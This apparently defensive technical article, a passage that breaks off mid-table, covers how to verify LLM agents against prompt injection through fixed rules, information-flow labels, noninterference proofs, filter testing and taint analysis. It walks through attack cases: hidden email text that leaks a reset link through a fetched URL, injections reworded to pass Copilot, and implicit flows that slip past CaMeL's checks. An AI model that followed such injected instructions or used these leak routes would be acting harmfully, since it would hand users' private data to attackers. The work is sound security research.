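# Verifying the security of LLM systems by design review and by testing filters

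## The attack, the property to be verified, and two ways to verify it

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers build products by connecting LLMs to tools, which are ordinary software that can search a mailbox, fetch a web page or send a message when the model outputs a request. These products often process text written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. In this attack, content the model reads contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

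An assistant summarises its user's email and can also fetch web pages. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One of them is from an attacker, who can send email to the user but has no access to the mailbox. It contains a paragraph in white text on a white background that tells the assistant to find the latest password-reset email, add its contents to the end of the address `evil.example/log?text=`, and open that page before writing the summary. The assistant's software pastes all the messages into the model's prompt. The model outputs a request to fetch the address, the fetch tool carries it out, and the attacker's server logs the full address, including the reset link. The user then gets a normal-looking summary.

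Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the data can't become a command. LLMs have no equivalent, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A prompt is a single sequence of tokens, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to give priority to its user or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Security therefore depends largely on what the surrounding system lets an attacker get by steering the model.

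### What data theft requires

Untrusted input is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or operator could have created. An outbound channel is any way an outsider can learn something from the system, such as a web request, an email, a loaded image or a visible refusal. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to an attacker through an outbound channel.

Willison observed in June 2025 that this kind of theft requires private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". The email assistant has all three, because its mailbox supplies the private data and the untrusted input, and its fetch tool is an outbound channel. If the developer removes the fetch tool and every other outbound channel, the model may still follow the stranger's instructions, but it cannot send out the reset link. Outbound channels are easy to miss, because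 an image that loads automatically or a link the user clicks can carry data in its address, just as a fetched page can.

Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* turned the observation into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in 2025. Within a session, an agent (a model that acts through tools) should have no more than two of these: untrustworthy inputs, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Meta added changing state to Willison's list, so the rule also covers harms that leak no data, such as deleted files.

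Counting capabilities is a coarse test, though. A system can have all the capabilities an attack needs and still be safe if no route connects them, for instance because the part that fetches web pages never receives anything from the part that reads email. To recognize that such a design is safe, a reviewer needs properties that describe how data flows between its parts.

### Integrity and confidentiality

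One such property is integrity, which means that untrusted input does not influence what leaves through an outbound channel. If the user's request stays the same, the system sends the same web requests no matter what the strangers' emails contain. The other property is confidentiality, which means that the system sends private data only to people entitled to read it.

Either property is enough to stop theft by injection. Under integrity, the stranger's email cannot make the assistant send a request it would not have sent anyway. Private data might still leave at the user's request, as when someone sends a tax return to an accountant. Under confidentiality alone, the stranger may be able to make the assistant open any page on the web, but the request contains no private data.

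Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express both as policies that their agent system, FIDES, checks before each tool call. The integrity policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. The confidentiality policy permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. They point out that the confidentiality policy limits the effect of an injection but does not prevent it. For example, an attacker could still use an email assistant to ask the victim's coworker to approve a risky request. With the integrity policy alone, private data can go to outsiders only in a trusted context, so Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional. This is a reasonable presumption, but it may be wrong because models also misread honest instructions.

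Integrity has to cover the contents of a message as well as the decision to send it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any mail, so no email can add an action to the plan. But if the user asks for a reply to a message from the attacker, hidden text in that message could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters. This would leak the data even though the assistant followed the approved plan.

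Neither property protects the summary itself. If the stranger's email contains a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, along with an instruction to put this first, the user may read it at the top of the summary and pay the wrong account. Nothing private left the system, and no outbound channel carried anything the stranger influenced. A summary of emails has to depend on the emails, so a rule against that dependence would abolish the product. OpenAI concedes the same about Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests: an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response", according to the help page quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. (All this assumes that the assistant displays its summary as plain text. If the display loads images from the web, the summary is an outbound channel too.)

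### The rule that an output depends on everything read

To check either property, a reviewer must know which inputs could have affected a given output. In ordinary software, the reviewer can work this out from the code. Nobody can yet do this reliably for an LLM, so design reviewers assume the worst case, that every output depends on everything the model has read.

FIDES applies the rule with labels, marks attached to data that record whether it is trusted and whether it is private, and that travel with the data as the system uses it. A model's response takes the combined label of everything in its prompt. A single untrusted item makes the combination untrusted, and the set of permitted readers shrinks to those whom every item allows. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both:

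$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

Suppose the email assistant reads nineteen messages from colleagues and one from a stranger. Everything it writes in the rest of the conversation then counts as untrusted and private, because those messages remain in the prompt. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a small programming language for agents, therefore gives the whole conversation one label that combines the labels of all the messages sent to the model.

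The rule also lets a reviewer check that a design is safe. An output cannot depend on untrusted input if the model produced it before that input arrived, or if it came from a separate model call that never received the input. The reviewer can confirm this from the order of the calls and how they are connected, without predicting what the model will write.

Such policies also block useful behaviour. A user who asks whether the restaurant in a friend's email is open tonight wants the assistant to read an email and then fetch a page, but an integrity policy forbids that sequence. In a long-running agent, the labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and treats more precise tracking through LLMs as an open problem.

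*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how pessimistic the rule is. In LLM calls reconstructed from 2,103 families of open-source code repositories, 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts did not reach the output. So the rule is right about most inputs to a single call, but its overestimates matter more when the output of one call becomes the input of the next.

Their tool prunes the excess dependencies by examining attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its text. Xu and colleagues prove that weak attention to an input cannot guarantee that the input had no effect. In one case they construct, an input receives an attention weight of about two billionths, yet a different value in its place would have flipped the output. They therefore set the pruning threshold statistically. When tuned to miss about 1% of true dependencies, Sightline removes 44–66%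 of the false ones, depending on the model.

That 1% is an average over call sites, the places in programs that call a model, and it holds if the calls in deployment resemble those used for calibration. An attacker has good reason to write text that does not resemble them. In one test, Xu and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on an agent, and an integrity policy using Sightline's labels (set to a looser 5% miss rate) blocked all 34 attack calls. This result is encouraging, but the attacks came from a public benchmark and were not written to fool Sightline. A developer who narrows the pessimistic rule in this way gets a more useful product but can claim only a miss rate, rather than a guarantee for every input.

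### A claim about all inputs and a claim about a rate

The two main kinds of protection differ in the same way. A fixed rule is a restriction that ordinary code enforces without relying on a model's judgement. A filter is a learned classifier or model that blocks inputs, outputs or actions it judges harmful.

A suitable fixed rule can support a no-flow claim: untrusted input cannot influence what leaves through a given outbound channel, whatever the model does. Write $q$ for the user's request and $u$ for the untrusted input. The claim is then

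$$\text{sent}(q,u) = \text{sent}(q,u') \quad \text{for every } q, u \text{ and } u'.$$

(The formal versions, called noninterference, also have to deal with randomness and with programs that never finish.) The words "for every" make the claim valuable. They extend it to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and they mean that a single counterexample refutes it.

For a filter, the corresponding statement is that a share $p$ of attacks from some collection $D$ gets through. Testers estimate $p$ by running a sample of these attacks and computing the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This estimate applies to $D$, and testing more samples from $D$ does not show whether it also applies to future attackers.

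In the email assistant, ordinary code could enforce a fixed rule. Before loading any email, it would extract the web addresses that the user typed in the request, fetch all of those pages, and switch off the fetch tool until the next request. A reviewer could then verify the no-flow claim from the design by confirming that the addresses come only from the user's typed words, that the emails load afterwards, that nothing from an earlier conversation carries over, and that the assistant has no other outbound channel. Sending hostile emails could reveal a mistake in the code, but even many failed attacks would add little to a correct argument about the order of events. The argument assumes that the user typed the request. If the user pastes in a paragraph from an attacker's website, the code would treat that untrusted text as trusted.

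Relaxing the rules slightly changes what the developer can claim. Suppose the model may read the emails first and then choose which of the typed addresses to open, if any. The attacker can no longer put a password in an address, but the model's choice can reveal information. With two addresses and at most one fetch, there are three possible outcomes, so each request can reveal up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits to someone who can observe both sites. This is the residual capacity, the number of bits an attacker can still extract through actions that the rules permit. The leak is tolerable for most secrets, but it is no longer zero, and it accumulates over repeated requests.

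Companies already ship fixed rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes browsing limited to cached pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant has a fetch tool that was meant to open only addresses the user had entered or its search tool had returned. In July 2026 Willison reported Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool also followed links inside pages it had already fetched, and an attacker can write those pages. Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's permission to follow such links. Because the flaw was in what the code allowed, the fix blocked that route however the attack was worded.

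A filter for the same assistant might be a classifier that scans each email and withholds any that appears to contain instructions for the assistant. Inspecting the design cannot establish how well this works. The developer needs to test the filter on both attack emails and honest ones, and count how many attacks succeed and how many honest emails are wrongly withheld. The second number could be high, since ordinary business email is full of instructions.

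Even a good test score needs careful interpretation. Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something from the other 5% works. David C notes that blocking known phrases leaves endless ways to reword an attack. Researchers at Cato AI Labs reworded an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Copilot rejected a direct instruction hidden in an email but followed a version presented as a routine business requirement.

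Some recent scores are far better than 95%. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack the auto mode of its programming agent Claude Code, in which an automatic safety check largely replaces the user's approval of each action. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded, across 72 scenarios that the firm had kept from Anthropic. In a separate study of clearly dangerous commands, the same mode would have blocked 89%, against 13.6% for human reviewers. The two results measure different things and show how much a rate depends on what the testers put in the sample. Willison, who reported both, welcomed the injection result and then proposed an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests. His doubt is compatible with the injection result, because a test of 72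 scenarios cannot establish the no-flow claim, which covers every attack.

A filter might catch the false notice about the supplier's bank account, which the fixed rule on fetching does not block. It also lets the assistant keep looking up restaurants. But a developer who leaves out the fixed rule to allow those lookups is also relying on the filter, at its measured detection rate, to protect the password-reset link.

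## What can be proved from a model of the design

Proving a no-flow claim requires a mathematical description of the design that specifies which calls the system makes, in what order, and what an outsider can observe. The description includes no assumptions about the LLM's answers, so a theorem about it holds whatever the LLM writes. But the theorem does not cover parts of the product that the description omits, and several of the failures below began in such parts.

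### Noninterference

The no-flow claim is a case of noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, explains it through pairs of runs: any two runs that differ only in the protected inputs must look the same to the observer. Write $x \sim x'$ for two inputs that differ only in their protected parts, and $\text{view}(x)$ for everything the observer sees when the system runs on $x$. Noninterference then requires

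$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{view}(x) = \text{view}(x').$$

Integrity and confidentiality both fit this formula. For confidentiality, the protected input is the private data and the observer is the attacker, so changing the reset link in the mailbox must not change anything the attacker receives. For integrity, the protected input is the stranger's email and the view consists of the actions that must stay trustworthy, such as the assistant's web requests. Because the formula compares two runs, a log of one run is not enough to establish that it holds, and often not enough to establish a violation, since the assistant might have sent an odd-looking request anyway.

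An LLM complicates the comparison because it samples its output, so an agent can behave differently on two runs with identical inputs. The formula then has to compare the probabilities of behaviors. Security checks also complicate the comparison, because an agent that halts when a check fails can reveal information by halting. Most information-flow guarantees are termination-insensitive, which means they allow this leak.

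Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a version that handles both complications for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents. Let $\mu(r)$ be the probability that a run finishes with result $r$, as the observer sees it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs get stuck at a failed check or never end. Let $\nu$ be the same function for a second input that differs only in its protected parts. The theorem states that some third function $\omega$ lies above both:

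$$\mu(r) \le \omega(r) \;\text{ and }\; \nu(r) \le \omega(r) \;\text{ for every } r, \qquad \sum_r \omega(r) \le 1.$$

Suppose that with one secret a program prints A or B with probability 0.5 each, and with another secret it prints A with probability 0.5, prints B with probability 0.3 and otherwise gets stuck. The theorem permits this pair because the first distribution can serve as $\omega$. The distributions differ only because some runs that would have printed B never finish. If the first secret instead gave A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and the second stayed the same, $\omega$ would have to assign at least 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the total probability of 1, so no LLMbda program can behave this way.

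If both runs are certain to finish, the condition requires the two distributions to be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing, which is 0.1 for the permitted pair. An agent that rarely fails to finish therefore leaks little in this way.

The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including agents that ask the LLM to write code and then run it. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The interpreter that runs their agents and calls the LLM is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that interpreter.

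### How labels spread in LLMbda

Every LLMbda value carries a label, which may include "untrusted", "secret", both or neither, and labels combine as they do in FIDES. The program also tracks the labels of the conditions it has branched on. If it branches on a secret, any result it computes inside the branch becomes secret too, because its existence reveals which branch the program took.

A conversation with the LLM has a single label, as the previous section described, and the LLM's reply inherits it. If the reply is code, the code runs under that label. An LLM that has read a stranger's email can therefore write any program, but everything the program computes will count as untrusted.

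If the agent kept everything in one conversation, it would lose most of its tools after reading the first email. LLMbda avoids this with two commands, `fork` and `clear`. The agent forks the conversation, clears the copy, and asks its question about the email there. The answer comes back labeled untrusted, and the original conversation resumes without the email. A developer can use these commands to separate trusted planning from reading untrusted data, without a framework that imposes the split on every agent.

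The labels matter when the program calls a tool. In one example, the user wants to send a meeting reminder to whoever wrote the latest email, which contains a hidden request to send a cancellation. The LLM writes the program before anything reads the email. A forked conversation then extracts the sender's address, and the email tool checks that the subject and body are trusted before sending. The reminder goes out as the user intended.

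The tool's policy does not check the recipient, and the recipient's address came from the email. Noninterference therefore guarantees that the attacker cannot alter the reminder's wording, but not that the reminder goes to the right person. Even when the language has a proof of noninterference, a reviewer has to read each tool's policy to learn what the proof protects.

### What "endorse" gives up

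Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. For these, LLMbda provides `endorse`, which removes the untrusted label from a value. The program can then use the value where a tool requires trusted input, but noninterference no longer limits the influence of whoever wrote the value.

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can weaken integrity but not confidentiality. A secret value remains secret after the program endorses it. Whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses, secrets cannot influence public outputs, except by affecting whether the program halts.

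How much integrity a program loses by endorsing a value depends on the value. If an agent endorses an email's category after checking that it is one of four permitted tags, the attacker controls at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. This bound comes from a counting argument and has not yet been formally proved. There is no useful bound of this kind for an account number. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program has to endorse whatever account number the file contains, so an attacker who can rewrite the file gets the money. In tests on banking tasks, the only successful attacks on the LLMbda agent worked this way. Information-flow rules cannot prevent them, because the user delegated the decision to the file and no such rule can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

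Code that runs under an untrusted label cannot use `endorse` to make a value trusted, because the result inherits the label of the running code. This stops an attacker from bypassing the check by including `endorse` in injected code. The protection fails if the program endorses the attacker's text before an LLM turns it into code, since the code then runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues therefore offer a stricter variant that marks endorsed values and prevents them from being endorsed again.

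### CaMeL and the gaps at its edges

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applies similar ideas to agents that run Python. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which splits the work between a planning model that never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

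1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program that carries out the task.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It stores what each tool returns in a variable, and the planning model does not see the contents.
3. Where the program needs to understand some text, such as the notes it has to summarise, it passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
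4. The interpreter records which data each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call it checks these labels against a policy, and may, for example, refuse to email private data to someone without permission to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes can corrupt the quarantined model's summary, but it cannot add a tool call to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, so the protection depends on what the planner writes. Garby and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without its policy checks. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop that could call each tool. An attacker could then choose the actions through the file, without changing the program.

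The label checks are supposed to catch bad data flows even when the plan permits them. CaMeL has no proof that they do, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for data to get past the checks.

The first is a missed label on a branch that the program does not take. Suppose the account balance is secret and the program has this form, a trick that J. S. Fenton described in 1974:

```python
rich = True
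tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret, but only if the assignment runs.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp = False` | Runs, so `tmp` becomes secret | Does not run, so `tmp` stays public |
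| `rich = False` | Does not run, so `rich` stays true and public | Runs under a public condition, so `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| `send_email(...)` | Runs, because `rich` is public | Does not run |

The outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold, even though every check passes. An attacker can't directly dictate this program, because CaMeL's planner never reads the attacker's text. But the checks are meant to catch flaws in the plan, and they miss this one. In the corresponding case, LLMbda halts when a program in a secret branch tries to add to a public conversation. Raising the conversation's label instead would have the same flaw as CaMeL, because the label would change only in runs that take the branch.

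The other gap is in the code around the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL uses an ordinary Python loop to rerun it with a corrected plan. This loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, yet each new attempt starts with clean labels. Leaking one such bit would be tolerable, since LLMbda's theorem allows that. But a program that adapts to each result could leak another bit on every attempt, and twenty bits are enough to identify a six-digit code. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

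Garby and colleagues avoid the problem by having their agent test its program on made-up data until it works, and then running the program once on the real data. Their theorem covers only one run at a time, so the problem would return if a developer put an LLMbda agent in an outer loop that restarted it after each failure.

Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system that lacked control-flow integrity even though each of its agents had it. A coordinating CaMeL agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never saw the instruction, but its program pasted the summary containing it into the request to the notification agent. The notification agent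 treats such requests as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added an email to the plan.

Their remedy sends instructions and data separately and forbids the instruction to depend on any tool's output. They also prove that, without such a restriction, almost any group of agents with an untrusted source has the flaw. (The proof assumes that users can request tasks that pass one tool's result to another.)

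### The narrower theorem for FIDES

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system has a theorem, but it covers only one agent loop. According to Garby and colleagues, the tools can vary but the loop's control structure is fixed. The theorem also treats the LLM as a deterministic function.

Its confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers private data that the system copies or transforms into an output, but not private data that only influences which action the system takes. An agent that sends an outsider "1" if a salary is above some figure and "0" otherwise can satisfy explicit secrecy, because neither message contains the salary. Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy, combined with checks on individual actions, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. That is plausible for an attack that sends a whole reset link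 at once, but less plausible for one that can repeat a question many times.

FIDES also has an optional rule that lets values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a policy check because they can carry only a little information. Costa and colleagues left it off in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor looking at a run cannot tell whether such a value was an intended release or a leak. An explicit `endorse` in the program at least shows where someone made the decision.

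### Why noninterference rejects useful agents

An assistant might answer emailed meeting requests from anyone with its user's free times. The user has agreed to this, but it violates noninterference because an attacker can send a request and get a reply that depends on the private calendar. One remedy is a policy that lists what the agent may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write such a policy for every task, and that the policy does not isolate what a prompt injection adds.

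Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, which is ordinary code that allows or denies each tool call, but the reference agent's LLM never obeys untrusted text. Let $\text{agent}(s,a)$ and $\text{ref}(s,a)$ be what the attacker sees from each when the private data is $s$ and the attacker's input is $a$. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for all $s_1$ and $s_2$,

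$$\exists a:\ \text{agent}(s_1,a) \ne \text{agent}(s_2,a) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists b:\ \text{ref}(s_1,b) \ne \text{ref}(s_2,b).$$

The assistant passes if, whenever an injection lets the attacker tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent does so as well. Suppose an email that is not a meeting request says "send your calendar", and the assistant sends it. The attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the assistant passes. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the assistant includes it, the assistant fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

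The criterion is lenient because the attacker's input to the reference agent can differ from the original input and can depend on the two secrets. Dongol gives the example of an agent that lets the attacker guess a secret once and replies "right" or "wrong". An injection makes it send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could tell any two secrets apart with the reference agent by guessing the first. Yet if the secret is a six-digit code, a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, while the injection always works. A stricter version, uniform relative security, requires that the choice of reference input not depend on the secrets, and this agent does not meet it.

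Under this criterion, an injection may leak a secret by another route if the plan already sends that secret to the attacker by design. If the developer then removes the tool that made the intended disclosure, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret. The agent now fails the test because the injection can still leak it, even though the agent has fewer tools. A monitor that denies every call always passes, because the reference agent runs under it too, so a developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

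### The fence theorem

The theorem applies to agents in which a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. An injection can make the LLM insert a tool call between the plan's steps, and that call can contain anything in the agent's memory. The attacker chooses which texts the LLM treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them.

A fence is a fixed rule that takes tools away from the agent when it reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that every plan is relatively secure if the fence revokes every tool an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and nothing ever restores those tools. This holds whichever texts the LLM obeys and at whichever steps, provided that each injection is a single call and the schedule on which the LLM obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's decisions. For agents that run indefinitely, Dongol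 also assumes that the LLM eventually returns to the plan after obeying injections.

The proof matches the agent's run step by step with one run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the LLM has not read any injection. Afterwards, the monitor silently denies each inserted call while the reference agent waits. The plan's own steps are the same in both runs. The attacker therefore sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown for the same input, which also satisfies the stricter, uniform criterion.

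An agent much like the email assistant illustrates the theorem. It looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows a summary. An instruction hidden in the email makes the LLM request a page from the attacker's website with the account number in the address. The request goes out unless there is a fence, in which case the monitor has already revoked the fetch tool. Revoking it doesn't affect the user's task, because the plan never fetches a page. But if a plan had to send a reply after reading the email, a fence that covered the email tool would block that step.

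The position of the fence matters. Dongol compares three plans in which the agent itself calls a lock that disables sending for the rest of the run:

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, between reading it and the lock |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Data already in memory, before the lock |
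| Early fence | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

The middle fence comes before the plan reads the secret, but too late to protect any private data the agent already holds from an earlier session. The LLM can send that data as soon as it has read the email. Dongol borrowed relative security from research on processors that run instructions ahead of time and leak data as a result. In that setting, a barrier just before the leaking code is enough, but an injection adds its own leaking call, so the fence has to come no later than the injection.

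Keeping tools blocked is harder when an agent handles one request after another, because later tasks need them. If the monitor restores the tools while the old email is still in the conversation, the LLM can then follow the email's instructions. The theorem extends to agents that restore tools only when they start a new session containing nothing from the old conversation.

It doesn't cover every injection that does more than make a single call. In another of Dongol's cases, an injected program takes the variable that holds the attacker's email and replaces its contents with a secret. The plan then sends that variable to the attacker as a reply. The injected program called no tool, so the fence had no call to block. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents this, as long as the fence covers any calls and reads they make.

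### Approving a tool and approving a call

Developers often let an agent that has read untrusted text send something once a person approves. Dongol shows that the approval needs to cover the exact message. Suppose Alice reads a draft reply and approves one use of the email tool. Before the plan sends the reply, a hidden instruction makes the LLM email her private data to an attacker. The monitor allows this because Alice has approved one use of the tool. Her own reply then fails because the injection has used up her approval.

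If Alice approves the exact arguments, the monitor denies the injected call unless the private data happens to be identical to her reply. In that rare case, the injected message and the planned one are the same, and only one goes out. An attacker who sees the contents and order of messages therefore learns nothing extra. Dongol proves this for every attack that uses the email tool, again assuming the LLM does not obey forever.

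An attacker who can time the messages also learns whether the private data matches the reply Alice approved, because the message leaves one step early when it does. The agent is therefore secure only against attackers who cannot time the messages. For most secrets, this leak is a much smaller risk than an approval that lets the LLM choose the message.

### What the 25 verdicts show

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. For the other six, the verdict depends on what the attacker can observe or on how an injection or the LLM behaves. Dongol chose the agents to isolate particular mechanisms, so these numbers are not a success rate. A verdict of "secure" covers only the attack in that example, unless the verdict names a wider class of attacks.

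The allow-list case shows why the scope matters. Its monitor permits the agent to fetch only one newsletter's address, and the agent is secure against two injections. One tells it to fetch the attacker's website, which the monitor refuses, and the other tells it to fetch the newsletter, which reveals nothing. A third injection tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and to try the attacker's website otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the fetch took place learns whether the secret is 0. The definition that compares only the contents and order of messages misses this leak because it does not compare runs with different numbers of messages. A proof of security under that definition therefore does not rule out leaks to an attacker who can count messages.

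Limits on the number of calls depend on timing in the same way as fences do. If a run is allowed only one email, an injection can use that email before the plan does. The injection can't send an email if the plan has already sent one before reading anything untrusted.

Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the LLM will recognise it as data. The proof about spotlighting assumes a worst-case LLM. No matter how the developer marks the text, some LLM would obey the marked version just as it obeyed the original. The agent is therefore secure only on the assumption that its LLM treats marked text as data. The proof shows that evidence for spotlighting has to come from tests of the LLM, not that real LLMs ignore the marks.

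Dongol's cases modelled on the dual LLM pattern show a similar trade-off between security and usefulness. Without labels, the quarantined model can quote the user's private notes in a reply to the attacker. With CaMeL-style labels, the agent is secure, but it also blocks the legitimate reply, because a reply drawn partly from private notes counts as private. In another variant, the plan sends the public value 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Either message passes the label check, but which one is sent leaks a fact about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels such choices, but Dongol did not model it.

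### The assumptions behind the theorem

The fence theorem applies to a product only if the product matches Dongol's description of it. Dongol lists seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What the product has to ensure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | An interpreter runs the plan, and the LLM cannot skip or change its steps | The LLM chooses the tool calls as it goes |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read passes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent has a browser that bypasses the monitor |
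| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the prompt only after the monitor allows the read | The text arrives before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | A denied call has no effect that the attacker can see | A public log shows the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the web |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the LLM kept from untrusted text | Long-term memory carries an instruction over |
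| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan trusts | A calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Trusted execution rules out the many agents that have no fixed plan, where the LLM decides on each call after seeing the result of the previous one. Such an agent has no reference agent to compare it with, because its "own" plan would already depend on the untrusted text.

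The theorem also doesn't cover tools whose reply depends on the call. If the attacker runs a search engine, each query may contain private data, and the attacker can choose the results after reading the query. In Dongol's description, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and any page arrives later through a separate read. The theorem doesn't cover side channels either, such as inferring an assistant's replies from its encrypted network traffic.

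Relative security also does not cover an injection that makes the agent do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting files. The theorem compares only what the attacker learns, so an agent can be relatively secure and still delete all its user's files. A fence that revokes the delete tool would still stop this.

The model of the design restricts when the LLM obeys an instruction, but a real LLM with an account number in its prompt could follow one such as "make the request now if the number is even". Dongol leaves this kind of behaviour to future work. If the monitor denies every injected call without a visible effect, the attacker can observe little apart from timing, but the published theorem does not prove that.

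### What a proof establishes about a running product

A checked proof removes most doubt about whether a theorem follows from its definitions. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of the AI programming agent Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked every one. People still had to confirm that the formal definitions matched those in the paper. For a product, someone also has to confirm that the definitions match the software.

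LLMbda reduces that work because the theorem is about the interpreter that runs the agent. The remaining assumptions concern what surrounds the interpreter. Garby and colleagues assume that each LLM reply depends only on the conversation and on chance, which would be false if the provider kept a hidden memory between calls. They also represent all tools and data sources inside the program, but a product has to connect to real ones. The developer also has to label the sources correctly. If the developer labels a mailbox that strangers can write to as trusted, the theorem still holds but gives no protection against the strangers' messages.

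A proof shows that no attack in the stated class succeeds if the product meets the proof's assumptions. An update can break those assumptions, for instance by adding memory or a new way to display replies. The product may then be insecure even though the proof is still valid, so the assumptions need checking again after each such change.

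## Checking designs and plans by program analysis

A reviewer can trace the email assistant's data flows by hand because it has one mailbox and one fetch tool. Larger products have many thousands of lines of code, and some agents write a new plan for every request, so nobody can recheck everything by hand after each change. Program analysis automates part of this work. It searches the source code before release, the agent's plan before it runs, or each tool call as it happens, for data flows that a policy forbids.

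### Following untrusted data through source code

Static taint analysis examines code without running it. The analyser starts from a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, which are operations such as sending a web request or running a command. It marks every value from a source as tainted and spreads the mark by fixed rules. If `y` is tainted and the code contains `x = y`, then `x` becomes tainted too. The mark also passes into functions through their arguments and out through their results. When a tainted value reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path, unless it finds a check on the path that makes the value safe.

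In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied this method to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to LLM applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. One server in the study lets an LLM view and edit text files. If the LLM asks to view a folder, the server pastes the folder's path into a shell command. The code checks that the path is absolute, but an absolute path can still contain characters that start a second command. An injection that controls the path could therefore run any command on the machine, including one that uploads files.

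Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, found 30 of 32 published vulnerabilities, while four existing tools found between 1 and 11. It missed two because it did not follow data through certain JavaScript constructs. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 servers:

| Result | Count |
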